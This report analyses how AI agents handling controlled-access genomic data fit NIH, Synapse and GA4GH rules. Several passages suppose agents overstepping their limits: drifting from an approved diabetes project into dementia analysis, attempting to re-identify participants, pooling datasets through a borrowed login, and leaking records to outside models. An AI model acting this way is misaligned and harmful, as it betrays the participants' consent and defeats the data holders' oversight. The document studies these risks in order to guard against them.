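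The model's accuracy was measured against the specialists' answers, which were not independent of the model. In the validation rounds, the specialists settled on the right answers while comparing them with the model's output, which may have swayed them toward it. They also co-authored the paper. Because data access committees disagree about what terms allow, the model may sometimes have been marked wrong for a reasonable reading, or marked right for a mistake it shared with the specialists.

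It is unclear how many errors came from the search and how many from the reading. If neither search picked the chunk containing a restriction, GPT-4.1 never received it. The two searches together pass on between five and ten chunks, or very roughly 7,500 to 15,000 words, which may cover most of a short form but could easily miss a clause in a long one. *Quality by Design in AI Applications* (Schorpp, 2026) describes similar trouble with other tools, early retrieval systems in Boehringer's regulatory affairs department that generally worked well but occasionally produced unexpected results. GPT-4.1 can take in far more text than a consent form contains, so an obvious experiment is to skip the search and give it the whole form.

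The team tried chunks of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens on the first 438 forms and kept the largest because it had the best average. That average masked lower accuracy on the broad permissions that matter most to an outside researcher with a new question. Larger chunks helped with narrow questions, such as whether the company may develop diagnostic tests for the trial disease. But accuracy fell from 82% to 73% on whether it may develop any diagnostic product, and from 89% to 82% on whether it may study any disease.

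GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Newer ones probably read consent forms better, though a stronger model won't fix a vague question or find a clause that the search left out. There is little published evidence, and Amugongo and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of language models reading consent forms for data reuse, in which a chatbot scored 96.6% on two forms.

In *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) ran a related test with access requests instead of consent forms. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant written policies and 14 invented requests for company data. The model could approve, deny or conditionally approve each request. It approved all four requests that it should have approved, but denied only two of the five that it should have denied. It conditionally approved the other three, including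 one to share data with an outside party without an agreement.

The team then added fixed rules that override the model, such as denying any request with no stated purpose. With these rules, the system denied all five requests that should have been denied and got 13 of the 14 requests right. The rules match the three failures fairly closely, and the team tested them on the same 14 requests, so the perfect score on denials is weak evidence of how the system would handle new cases. The direction of the errors is more informative, because this model too was better at granting permission than at refusing it.

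### Choosing a default

Missing a prohibition is usually worse than missing a permission. If the model misses a permission, a dataset goes unused for a while. That fails the participants, who gave their data so that people would study it, but the researcher who wanted the data has good reason to ask for a second look. If the model misses a prohibition, researchers use the data in a way that participants refused. The participants won't know, so they can't object, and the researchers have no reason to check. By the time somebody notices, the data may already be part of a trained model.

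A sensible default is therefore to treat any use that a consent form doesn't mention as refused. The second prompt revision applied this default only to forms that restrict use of the data with wording such as "strictly for the purposes described". It added a question to check for such wording, and if the form contained it, the tool changed every "not mentioned" to "no".

*A Policy Profile for Croissant* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a stricter version for restrictions that somebody has already coded. Croissant is a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, and since January 2026 its descriptions can include use restrictions. But the standard doesn't define what a program should do with a restriction it can't evaluate. Chernov's addition makes the program refuse because, as he points out, a restriction that the program may skip is only a suggestion.

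Applying this default to every consent form would block some uses that a careful reviewer would have allowed, because the specialists marked 35% of the answers about recipients and purposes as "not mentioned", and all of those would become refusals. The default would also help only when the model recognizes that a form is silent, not when it wrongly answers "yes". It wouldn't work for the question about other restrictions, where "no" is the ordinary answer for a form without any. The model answered "no" for 435 forms, 98 of which did have a restriction. Treating all 435 as refusals would also block the 337 that had none.

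For that question, asking a person is the better default. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a system for company data in which a GPT model compares the stated purpose of a request with the written terms and lists possible violations. The data's owner then approves or rejects the request. Boehringer's tool also leaves the decision to reviewers, who can correct any answer. However, Amugongo and colleagues did not test whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes, and they warn that people may trust the model too much.

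A reviewer can check a reported restriction in seconds by reading the passage the model quoted. When the model reports no restrictions, it has no passage to quote, so the reviewer has to read all of the form's sections on data use to check the answer. That would take up much of the five minutes the tool saves.

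## The NIH data agreement applied to an AI agent

Even if the diabetes laboratory's agent reads both consent limits correctly, it is still working under a contract, the Data Use Certification. The current version applies to anyone who has used the data since January 25, 2025. It limits who may handle the data, what they may do with it and where they may send it, and it sets out what they must destroy at the end. The contract doesn't mention AI, but according to NIH's policy page *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's rules are meant to govern AI even where they don't mention it.

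### Approved users are people

Under term 1 of the agreement, the approved users are the principal investigator, the senior people named in the request (including the university's IT director), and any "trainee, employee, or contractor" working on the project under their direct oversight. All of these people have a job or a contract. The university also promises that its approved users have reviewed and understood NIH's principles for responsible use, and an agent can't take on that duty.

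The definition in term 14 might be read to include software, because it begins with "a user approved by" the committee and doesn't use the word "person", but NIH's other rules leave very little room for that reading. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires repositories to check each applicant's identity and to log the first and last name of the user behind each login and download. If an agent downloaded data with the principal investigator's login, the log would show the principal investigator's name. A separate field records the browser or program that made the connection, so someone who checked it might be able to detect the agent.

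If an agent isn't a user, it could be a tool, a contractor or an outside computer system. Treating it as a tool, like a statistics package, is the natural reading when everything runs on the laboratory's own server. Using a tool on data isn't "distributing" the data, and the person who starts the program remains the user. Oddly, an investigator could then have an agent do the entire analysis without mentioning it in the research use statement, even though one who hires a contractor just to clean the data must describe that service there, and a contractor from outside the university must file a separate request.

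Treating the agent as a contractor would fix the disclosure problem, but the rest of the contractor rule doesn't fit. The rule requires a contract that binds any of the contractor's employees who have access to the data, and the agent has no employees, although an AI company does.

An agent whose model runs on a company's servers most closely fits the agreement's terms for a cloud service or "third-party IT system". The agreement's definition of a cloud provider includes companies that offer software as a service. If the request process calls for a Cloud Use Statement, the investigator must name the provider, state which security standard it meets and explain how the project will use it. The committee then at least learns about the service before the work begins.

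NIH has not chosen among these readings. In practice, the more useful question is usually who receives the data when the agent runs, because the agreement's transfer rule depends on that.

### Identification, transfer and destruction

Term 4 forbids approved users from identifying or contacting participants, using the data alone or together with other information. The current version adds a promise to "make no attempt" to do so, directly or indirectly, so a failed attempt is also a violation. An agent could make such an attempt without bad intent. For example, it might find a participant in the heart study with an implausible age at death and, to check for a data error, search the web for an obituary that matches the recorded age, state and rare diagnosis. A human analyst would probably realize partway through that they were trying to identify a participant, but the agent may treat the search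 as data cleaning.

The same term forbids generating information, such as facial images, that could let others readily identify a participant. An agent that turned a head scan into a three-dimensional picture to illustrate a report could break this rule without looking anybody up. It is less clear how the rule applies to joining records from different datasets. Geneticists routinely check for people who appear in two datasets, because counting them twice distorts the results. If the agent finds such a person in both the heart study and the diabetes study and joins the two records, the fuller profile would be easier to identify, even though the agent hasn't identified anyone.

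Term 6 forbids distributing the data, or any data derivative, to "any entity or individual not identified in the approved request" without NIH's written approval. An agent could break this term by uploading a table to an online charting service, publishing its code with a sample file still in the folder, or sending results with participant-level rows to a co-author at another university. Outside collaborators need their own approved requests, with the same title and research use statement. An agent that can use the laboratory's email would therefore have to know which colleagues hold an approval.

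When the project closes, Term 13 requires the university and its approved users to destroy every copy, version and data derivative, including data in cloud storage, databases and saved images of virtual machines. After a long agent run, this could mean deleting dozens of intermediate files, a search index built from the records, and snapshots of the environment in which the code ran, as well as the two original downloads.

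The university may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data it needs to satisfy the law, a journal or its own retention policy. It may use that copy only to support findings already made, and not for a new question, even one that the original request would have covered. If the laboratory later gives an agent general access to its server and asks it a new question about diabetes, the agent could find the archived copy and have the key to it. Using the copy would break term 13, even though NIH had once approved the research.

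For studies that NIH's genomic policy doesn't cover, the standard terms in the guidebook are looser. Their transfer and destruction clauses refer to the datasets and their copies, but not to data derivatives. These clauses might therefore not apply to a model trained on such a study, although the stricter terms would apply to the same model trained on dbGaP data. If the agent merged the two sources, the laboratory would have to follow the stricter terms for anything made from both.

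### Prompts as disclosure

NIH applied the transfer rule to generative AI in March 2025, in a notice called *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. Under this notice, anyone who shares controlled-access data with a public generative AI tool, through a prompt or any other interface, violates term 6, even if they only wanted help with a confusing column. A summary that NIH posted in May 2025 under the same title lists public generative AI tools among "unauthorized users", so NIH apparently does treat software as a user, at least for the purpose of excluding it.

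The rule is easy to follow when a person uses a chatbot, because the person has to decide to paste the data in. With an agent, the output of each step goes to the model automatically, so a laboratory that tells its staff never to paste data into a chatbot may still send thousands of records to the agent's model. To comply, the laboratory has to control what goes back to the model. It could, for example, let the code run on the full data but return only column names, error messages and totals above a minimum size. The error messages also need checking, because many programs print the value that caused the error.

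The notice also covers models that approved users make from the data. NIH considers a generative model, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to be a data derivative. Approved users may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep it after close-out, but they may renew an expiring project to keep using the model.

The notice is unclear about whether researchers may train such models at all. One passage lists training on the data among the acts that may risk disclosure and "thus" violate term 6, but the closing paragraph lets approved users continue developing generative models if NIH has approved that use. WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice to the university's researchers, interprets the rule as requiring NIH's approval for training. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) likewise tells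 researchers that they may continue if they have approval. This is the only reading under which both passages have an effect, so a laboratory that plans to train a model should say so in its request.

An agent might train one without any such plan. If the diabetes study has many missing values, the agent could fit a generative model of the patient records and use it to fill the gaps. Or it could produce an artificial dataset to publish with the paper, reasoning that artificial patients have no privacy to protect. Either way, the laboratory would have a data derivative that nobody had asked for, and publishing the artificial dataset might also be a forbidden transfer.

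### Private services, local models and memory

The notice forbids "public generative AI tools (e.g., third party tools)", but a third-party tool is not necessarily public. For example, a university may have a contract under which an AI company keeps the university's prompts separate, doesn't train on them and deletes them after a set time.

There is a reasonable argument that NIH could allow an agent to send the data to an outside model service. The agreement lets universities put the data on a commercial cloud if they secure it, and NIH's security standards (2024) expressly cover third-party computing infrastructure. If an approved request names the model service in a Cloud Use Statement, the company running the service is arguably no longer an entity "not identified" in the request.

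NIH's treatment of imputation servers supports the same conclusion. Imputation fills in the parts of a genome that a test didn't measure by comparing them with a reference panel of complete genomes, and approved users may upload controlled data to a server at NIH's heart institute for this purpose. In the draft policy of December 2025, NIH (2025) explains that this doesn't break term 6 because the server is secure, encrypts the results, and deletes the data after seven days. A contracted model service could offer similar protections. But NIH permits imputation servers only in limited circumstances. The draft considers letting approved users run their own, and would require NIH or another federal agency to fund or operate them. A commercial AI company would not normally meet that condition. Until NIH answers the question directly, a laboratory that relies on its contract with an AI company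 is taking a risk, and it would be sensible to ask for written approval first.

Running an open-weight model on the university's own compliant server removes most of the transfer problem, since the prompts never leave the server. The server and the agent's working environment still have to meet the security standard. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records an answer from a question session that software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, need vulnerability scans before they handle controlled data. An agent that installs new software as tasks require would keep changing what the university had scanned. A local agent can also leak data through its tools. If it searches the web for a rare combination of variant and symptom that it found in one participant, the search company receives that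 combination.

The notice doesn't mention an agent's logs or memory. Logs are the simpler case, because a transcript that contains rows from the dataset is a copy of those rows. Term 6 therefore limits who may see the transcript, and term 13 requires its destruction. Both terms would cover any transcript that the laboratory stores with an outside service for debugging.

The agreement is harder to apply to an agent's memory, because agents often save short notes for later tasks. The note "The glucose column is in the wrong units before 2009" describes the dataset and reveals nothing about any participant, while "Participant 4417 has an unusual variant and developed diabetes at 19" is clearly controlled data. Many notes would fall between these, such as a list of the variants that best predicted diabetes in a subgroup of thirty people. Term 14 defines a data derivative only as data derived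 from a controlled dataset, with two examples. Read literally, that includes every note and every result, but NIH can't mean it literally, since the agreement also encourages researchers to publish their findings. The cutoff for a derivative lies somewhere between a published average and an imputed genome, and an agent writing notes has no guidance on where.

The same gap affects ordinary predictive models. The notice covers generative AI, but the laboratory wants a formula that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes. Researchers routinely publish the coefficients of such formulas. A large neural network trained for the same purpose might retain far more information about individual participants, but the notice doesn't clearly cover it because it isn't generative.

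### When an agent follows a lead

Term 1 requires an amendment to add a dataset or a collaborator, and a new request for any use outside the approved project. An agent can break this rule through purpose drift even if it stays within the participants' consent. In purpose drift, a run starts with the approved question and moves to a different one through steps that each seemed reasonable.

The table applies the terms to steps that the laboratory's agent might take. NIH has not ruled on these cases.

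| Agent's step | Consent limits | Approved request | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the diabetes model for ancestry | Inside | Inside | Nothing |
| Test the diabetes variants against dementia, in the heart study | Inside | Outside | A new request |
| Add a third dbGaP dataset to the diabetes model | Depends on the dataset | Outside | An amendment |
| Map where the participants' ancestors came from | Outside | Outside | Nothing would suffice, because the consent limits exclude it |
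| Ask a new diabetes question after close-out | Inside | Outside | A new request |

Running the dementia test is the agent's most likely mistake. The test is health research, which the heart study's participants allowed, and a good scientist who noticed the pattern would want to run it. An agent that checked only the dataset's DUO code would approve its own plan. To catch the problem, it would also need to read the research use statement and judge whether two paragraphs about predicting type 2 diabetes cover dementia research.

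Term 1 governs use, so the laboratory violates it as soon as the agent runs the test, whether or not anybody publishes the result. NIH posts research use statements publicly, so outsiders can compare them with the resulting papers, but not with the forty analyses that an agent tried and discarded.

One partial safeguard is to check the outcome variable, which is what each analysis tries to predict. The project allows the agent to screen every column in the heart study as a possible predictor of diabetes, including an intelligence score, but not to make intelligence the outcome. A program could stop the agent whenever the outcome isn't on an approved list. This would catch the dementia test with almost no effort, but it would miss drift that keeps the same outcome, such as a diabetes model whose real product is a comparison between ancestral groups.

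Stopping to ask also delays the research, because a committee takes weeks to answer a request and an agent may produce several leads in an afternoon. Researchers will be tempted to describe their projects so broadly that any lead fits. The guidebook discourages this by requiring the statement to cover the objectives, the study design, the analysis plan and how the research fits the data use limitations. An honest plan for an agent might have to list the kinds of question the agent may pursue and when it must stop and ask the committee.

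The agreement exempts investigators who supplied the original data, and their collaborators, from the limit on scope. They may go beyond the project described in the request if they have any required ethics approval and meet the study's other terms. The diabetes study's own team could therefore give an agent more freedom with that dataset than the laboratory could.

Separate terms apply to people who build software for NIH's repositories. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), approved developers get access for two years, must revise their use statement before any new use, and need an ordinary data access request before they do research. If a team tested an agent on real records under these terms and the agent began answering a scientific question, the team would be doing research. Most laboratories that build their own agents won't be developers under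 these terms. COGR, an association of research universities, explains in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that a tool made for one's own research generally counts as methods development, which falls under the ordinary agreement.

### What NIH has proposed since

NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published in May 2025, described the limits on keeping and sharing generative models as a temporary pause and invited comments until July 16. NIH asked how great a risk data leakage from trained models poses, which privacy techniques reduce it, and what else might help. It promised guidance on how researchers could retain and share models. NIH did not ask about agents that send data to a model one step at a time, although it had treated prompts as a form of disclosure in a notice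 two months earlier. The comments are now public in NIH's *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

The draft Controlled-Access Data Policy followed in December 2025. It lists 11 types of human data that NIH-funded institutions would have to protect, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. The protection would last throughout the life of the data, even if the institution never shared them through a repository. This would matter a good deal for agents, because the policy would cover data that a laboratory had collected itself and was still analyzing. But neither the draft's requirements nor its proposed changes to the genomic policy include a rule about AI.

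NIH received 142 comments by March 18, 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked it to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. The request is fair because the present rules make reproducibility difficult. If a laboratory publishes a result that depends on a generative model and then closes the project, it must delete the model, and nobody can check the result against the original model. Term 13 lets universities keep the minimum data needed for scientific transparency, but the notice cites the same term as the reason the model must be deleted.

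Other commenters were more concerned with security. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC, 2026) supported NIH's aims but objected to the draft's scope, given that NIST SP 800-171 is now the standard for protecting controlled data. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, focused on which data types need controlled access and how much security to expect.

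Some of NIH's other rules have taken effect in the meantime. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026), a presentation by an NIH official, gives January 27, 2026 as the starting date for standard access procedures and April 1 for the security requirements, both later than NIH first announced. But as of early December 2026, NIH does not appear to have finalized the draft policy or issued the promised guidance on AI, and the temporary pause has lasted more than 20 months.

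NIH is also encouraging the kind of work that the pause makes difficult. In October 2026, it announced that it would work with the US Department of Energy, the research organization Biohub and others to prepare existing biomedical data for very advanced AI models of human biology (NIH, 2026). If that effort draws on controlled-access data, NIH itself will have to decide how to keep and share a model trained on that data.

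### Leakage against delay

NIH argues for strict rules because generative models can memorize parts of their training data and reveal them later. Its request for comment cites five papers on privacy leaks and ways to limit them. The harm would be hard to undo because, although a repository can cut off a user who misbehaves, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and participants can't change their genomes. NIH has acted on a similar risk before, withdrawing genomic datasets in 2008 when aggregated results turned out to be identifying.

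That supports caution about releasing models more than it supports deleting every model at close-out. A model on a secure server with a few approved users is about as dangerous as the data it came from, and term 13 already allows some of that data to be kept. The risk must also vary with the model's size, how often each record appeared in its training and what privacy techniques its makers used. The notice applies the same rule to all generative models, which is defensible as a stopgap while NIH works out which differences matter, but becomes less so the longer it lasts.

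Researchers' main complaint is that security rules slow their work, and there is some evidence that they do. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, *Science*, 2026) describes Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville who needed brain scans and questionnaires from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. He didn't need the study's genomic data, but access to any of its data required servers that met NIST SP 800-171, and his university didn't have them. His group lost access for two months before it found a limited workaround.

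Several scientists made similar points in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that researchers with fewer resources can't easily meet the standard, which in effect stops them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead the ABCD Study, supported protecting participants but argued that the government wrote SP 800-171 for information that could affect national security, not for de-identified research data. Both have a professional interest in easier access, and one group's two-month delay doesn't show how much the rules have hindered research overall.

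These complaints are also about secure servers, so they are not evidence that the ban on public AI tools has slowed anybody down. Relaxing SP 800-171 would not settle whether a laboratory may use a contracted model. But the two rules do interact for agents, because the safest way to comply with the ban is to run the model locally on a server that meets SP 800-171, which Lynn's university lacked. A well-funded laboratory can pay for such a server and avoid the uncertainty, while a poorer one has to choose between a hosted model that NIH may not allow and no agent at all.

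## The Synapse connector: an agent using a researcher's access rights

Sage Bionetworks, a US nonprofit that runs the biomedical data repository Synapse, offers a connector, which is software that gives AI agents access to the repository. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside data sources. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Synapse.org Connector*, it came out in October 2025 with Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic's version of Claude for researchers. It also works with other companies' AI products. The agent has no Synapse account, so it signs in as the researcher and can access whatever the researcher can.

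### One session, from sign-in to answer

Suppose the head of the diabetes laboratory asks Claude to search Synapse for gene activity data from people with diabetes. The session runs as follows:

1. A browser window opens, and the researcher logs in to Synapse and consents to the connection.
2. Synapse issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to later requests in place of a password.
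3. The connector offers the model its tools. To save space in the model's context, it shows only two at first, one for searching Synapse and one for fetching an item's record, along with a way to find and call the rest.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the search terms. The connector sends the request to Synapse with the researcher's token.
5. Synapse checks what the researcher may see and returns an answer. The text of that answer goes to the model.

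According to Sage Bionetworks' *Using Synapse as an OAuth Server*, an access token lasts 24 hours. Software can also request a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without another login. A refresh token expires only after 180 days without use, so an agent that ran once a month could stay connected indefinitely unless the researcher revoked its access.

Each token carries scopes, which are the kinds of action it allows. For example, reading an item's metadata requires the scope "view". Anthropic keeps the tokens in an encrypted vault. Claude requests the scopes that a connector lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests the scopes that the login server publishes, which Anthropic acknowledges may be broader than the connector needs. Software can drop scopes when it refreshes a token, but Sage describes no way to limit a token to one dataset or project.

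### Metadata or files

Sage says explicitly that the connector never downloads file contents. If the agent requests a genome file, it gets the file's record and not the sequence. Anthropic's *Using the Synapse.org Connector in Claude* is vaguer and describes "(meta)data retrieval", subject to each project's access controls.

PyPI's *Synapse MCP Server*, a repost of an early release, lists five tools, which search Synapse, fetch an item's record, fetch its annotations, list a folder's contents and trace how somebody produced a file. By November 2026, Glama's *synapse-mcp*, a directory's copy of Sage's documentation, listed 73 tools, of which 48 only read and 25 create, change or delete things. One of the 25 changes an item's sharing settings, so an agent could share a folder with the wrong team in a project the researcher administers.

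It is unclear whether Sage's hosted server offers those 25 tools. Scalekit, a company that links agents to outside services, lists 48 tools for the same connector and marks them all read-only. Sage handles reading and writing separately, so a laboratory can block the writing tools if its AI software lets it set permissions by tool.

Metadata can still be sensitive. Annotations are labels attached to an item, such as "cancer_type=glioma", which appears in one of Sage's example searches. If a file holds one participant's sequence, that label reveals the participant's diagnosis. The connector also returns submitted forms and wiki pages, which can contain anything a project's team chose to write. An earlier version could query Synapse tables, according to an older copy of the documentation in Glama's *Synapse MCP Server*. Those queries would have sent rows of actual data to the model, but the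 later lists no longer include them.

An agent can also get the files without the connector. Sage Bionetworks' *Using the Synapse MCP Server* suggests a prompt that asks the agent to find a dataset from ROSMAP, a US study of aging and dementia, and then write Python code to download it and load it into a table. The code uses Sage's ordinary Python software. If the agent can run code on a machine where the researcher has saved a Synapse login, it can download the dataset itself, and whatever it prints from the table goes to the model. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its agent sees only metadata just because the connector returns only metadata.

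### Whether the agent sees the conditions of use

In Synapse, data contributors control who can use their content and under what conditions, according to Sage Bionetworks' *Synapse Governance*. The repository records formal conditions as access requirements, which each user must meet individually. A requirement on a folder applies to everything inside it, and requirements are cumulative, so a file may carry its own conditions as well as those of its folder and project.

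Sage Bionetworks has a service that lets software read an access requirement, but none of the connector's 73 tools is for reading one. The agent can find out whether the researcher may read, change or delete an item, and who else has access to it, but those answers don't include what the access is for.

The connector's instructions to the model don't fill this gap. In a version of the server code from autumn 2025, also stored by Glama, they tell the model to review an item's metadata for attribution and licensing but don't mention conditions of use. The search tool's description also refers the model to annotations and wiki pages for licensing details.

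The agent would therefore learn that a dataset is for diabetes research only if a contributor had also written this in a wiki page or an annotation and the agent read it. Without such a note, the agent couldn't distinguish the dataset from one with no restriction. Sage could probably fix this easily, because the service that returns the requirements already exists. The agent would still have to interpret them, and GPT-4.1's results on consent forms suggest that this step needs checking.

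### Sage's warning about outside AI services

Sage publishes a compliance notice with the connector, and Glama reproduces the notice in *Data Privacy and Terms of Service Compliance*. According to the notice, when the model runs on an outside service, the researcher's queries and Synapse's responses go to the AI provider, which may store or log them. Synapse's terms of service prohibit users from redistributing data, and Sage warns that storage by the provider "could be interpreted as unauthorized redistribution".

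Sage considers three arrangements safe: a business service whose contract protects the data, a model that runs on the user's own machines, and an environment where the user controls how long data are kept. It advises caution with consumer services and gives Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Claude is a slightly awkward example, since Sage offers the connector through Claude's directory and Anthropic's tutorial has instructions for individual users as well as organizations. Sage presumably means consumer accounts.

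A business account only partly removes the concern. Anthropic doesn't train models on data from its Team and Enterprise plans, and it trains on consumer data only if the user opts in. But it logs the inputs and responses of tool calls, and its connector terms don't exempt business accounts. Anthropic may therefore keep copies of Synapse's responses even if it never trains a model on them. In its notice, Sage asks for contractual guarantees but doesn't say how long a provider may keep a log, so the laboratory's university would have to check its own contract. For dbGaP data, NIH's rule on prompts also applies. Dartmouth, in a security review of Claude's connectors, calls this a chain-of-custody problem because the data pass through several organizations.

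The notice makes the user responsible for complying with the terms. The connector's listing in Claude's directory, which PromptArmor reproduces, extends that responsibility to "any data use restrictions". This is reasonable, since researchers accepted those conditions when they applied for access. But a researcher may have applied two years ago, and the agent now choosing the steps can't look up the conditions through the connector.

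### What a valid token leaves unchecked

Suppose the laboratory has approval for a Synapse dataset restricted to diabetes research. On Monday its agent fetches the dataset's record for the diabetes project, and on Thursday it fetches the same record while following a lead about dementia. Synapse receives two identical requests, with the same item number and a token for the same researcher. It can check that the token is valid and that the researcher has met the requirements, but the requests don't include a purpose.

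Once Synapse has sent an answer, it also has no control over what the agent does with it. The agent might use the answer once and discard it, save it in a memory file, or pass it to another connector that sends email.

People can misuse their logins in the same way, but agents worsen the problem because a login covers all of a researcher's approvals. A senior researcher may have collected eight approvals over several years, each for a different project. She probably remembers roughly which dataset belongs to which project, and she is unlikely to open all eight in one afternoon. An agent asked to find anything useful might open all eight and combine them.

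### How Passports and visas carry an approval

GA4GH has a standard for proving to a data server that a researcher has approval. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, describe a Passport as a machine-readable identity that carries a researcher's roles and permissions. Each permission or role is a separate signed statement called a visa. There are five types, which can assert that the researcher:

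- has permission to use a controlled-access dataset
- has accepted particular terms
- counts as a genuine researcher under a stated standard
- holds a particular role at an institution
- is the same person as the holder of another account

After a data access committee approves a request for a controlled dataset, the data archive records the decision. A visa issuer turns that record into a digitally signed visa. When the researcher logs in, a service called a Passport broker confirms who they are and collects their visas. The system that controls access to the data, called a clearinghouse, then checks the signatures and compares the visas with its access policy. It denies access if a visa is missing or can't be verified.

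Under GA4GH's specification, a visa records its type, what it asserts, who made the assertion and when, and when the visa expires. The data server can require visas from more than one source, such as a committee's approval and a university's confirmation that the researcher still works there. If the researcher moves to another university, the second visa is no longer valid and access ends, even if nobody tells the committee.

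By 2021, the European Genome-phenome Archive could deliver visas on behalf of 1,349 committees, and NIH had built a broker that used dbGaP as its first source of approvals. Synapse also supports the standard. An outside application can query particular access requirements, and Synapse returns a visa for each one the researcher has met. Software can therefore already get proof of approval for the data available through the connector.

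A visa of the first type identifies a person and a dataset. None of the five types describes the project, so a server that checked the laboratory's visas would treat the diabetes analysis and the dementia analysis the same way. Voisin and colleagues also note that the standard doesn't specify which issuers a server should trust, and that the data holder may have only a contract to control what happens to data after researchers download it to their own computers.

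### Proposals for agent passports

A Passport describes a human user, so an agent that presented one would appear to be that user. GA4GH began to discuss this in public in October 2025 at its *Agentic Science* session, which covered how agents could use Passport and other GA4GH standards to query data held in many places. GA4GH also promised early prototypes.

At its next working meeting, in April 2026, GA4GH asked directly whether Passports should exist for datasets, for research environments and for AI agents. The question appears in the description of *Passports for… data and people and agents, oh my!*, a session held on April 14. Two days later, *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* covered the roadmap for the next major version. Its list of priorities includes tokens limited to a single task, Passports that prove only identity, Passports for data, and "potentially AI agent passports". Another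 session that day, *Verifiable Credentials infrastructure for Passports’ visas use*, considered a newer kind of digital certificate that researchers, and potentially agents, could present to a repository.

Attaching passports to datasets might help agents at least as much as issuing passports to the agents themselves. GA4GH suggested that new visa types could represent data use agreements and restrictions. An agent that received such a visa with a dataset would have the use conditions that the Synapse connector now leaves out.

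These were all topics for discussion, and GA4GH does not appear to have published a specification for agent passports by early December 2026. Its Data Use and Researcher Identities group now lists a framework that represents data access policies with Passports, which GA4GH describes as "computable" and "visa-based". GA4GH's *Agenda*, the advance program for its autumn 2026 conference, included the reliability of AI in medicine but nothing on agents' access rights.

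GA4GH has also set up an AI Work Stream, its first new standing group since it adopted that structure in 2017. *GA4GH Connect session follow up* (Amos, 2025) traces the idea to the October 2025 session. Estrin, a science writer at GA4GH, reports that the group's leaders are Marc Fiume, who runs the genomics software company DNAstack, and Susheel Varma, the chief data officer of Sage Bionetworks. Sage therefore helps lead the standards work while running one of the connectors that those standards may cover.

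The group's four principles are transparency, replicability, governance and ethics, and measured effectiveness. Its planned output includes technical standards, tests of whether software follows them, and requirements for recording provenance, meaning where data came from and what happened to them. The description of its launch workshop, GA4GH's *Building trustworthy AI in genomics and health*, suggests that the first products might cover provenance, evaluation and interoperability. It doesn't mention permissions for agents, which GA4GH's Data Security group has taken up. A provenance standard could still help a laboratory trace which participants' data went into a file called "combined_clean".

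### A borrowed login compared with a permission of the agent's own

Instead of borrowing a researcher's login, an agent could use a delegated credential, through which the researcher gives it part of their access. GA4GH hasn't defined one for agents, but a useful version would probably list the researcher, the agent, the project, the datasets, the permitted actions and an end date. The data server would check that the researcher's approval was still valid and that the agent's request was within the access the researcher had delegated.

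The table compares the two for the diabetes laboratory.

| Event | Agent uses the researcher's login | Agent has its own permission for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests data approved for the researcher's other project | Server allows it | Server refuses |
| The project ends, but the researcher keeps other approvals | Agent can still connect | Permission expires |
| Somebody reviews the access log | Log shows the researcher | Log shows the researcher and the agent |
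| Agent tests the heart study's data against dementia | Server allows it | Server allows it |
| Agent sends records to an outside model | Server can't prevent it | Server can't prevent it |

The first three rows show improvements. The agent couldn't accidentally pool datasets from unrelated projects, a reviewer could distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's, and the laboratory could cancel one agent's permission without disconnecting the others.

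Nothing blocks the dementia test, because it uses the same data as the diabetes project. Adding the project's purpose to the credential, perhaps as a DUO code, would help only when the agent connects, because the credential would still list "diabetes" after the agent had moved on to dementia. A server that could release individual columns could better enforce the restriction by withholding the heart study's dementia diagnoses and intelligence scores. This would also block some legitimate work, because those columns might help predict diabetes.

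If researchers can issue credentials to their agents themselves, they can start quickly, but no committee considers whether the agent should have access. If a committee has to approve each credential, the laboratory may wait weeks for a run that takes an hour. A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to approve the use of agents once, as part of the data access request, and for the researcher to issue short-lived credentials within that approval.

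A narrow credential also works only if the agent can't reach a broader one. If the researcher's personal Synapse token is saved on the machine where the agent runs its code, the agent can download every dataset that the token covers, whatever its own credential allows. Laboratories can deal with this without waiting for a new standard. They can run the agent under a separate computer account with no saved logins, block the connector's write tools, and have a person download the approved files for each project.

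## Checking an agent against written terms while it works: AudAgent and Anumati

A narrow credential can keep the diabetes laboratory's agent away from datasets it has no approval for, but it can't stop the agent from misusing a dataset it is allowed to open. The laboratory could put the terms of its agreement in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow them. It could also run a second program that checks each of the agent's steps against the terms. AudAgent and Anumati are designs for the second approach. How much a laboratory needs them depends on how well agents keep to limits on their own.

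### How well agents keep to limits

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, using invented records. Each task required only part of the available data. In one task, the agent needed two values from a patient's record, glucose and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar). It could request those two fields or the whole record, which also contained the patient's national identity number and home address. The researchers counted the tasks in which an agent received personal data it didn't need, whether or not it repeated that data.

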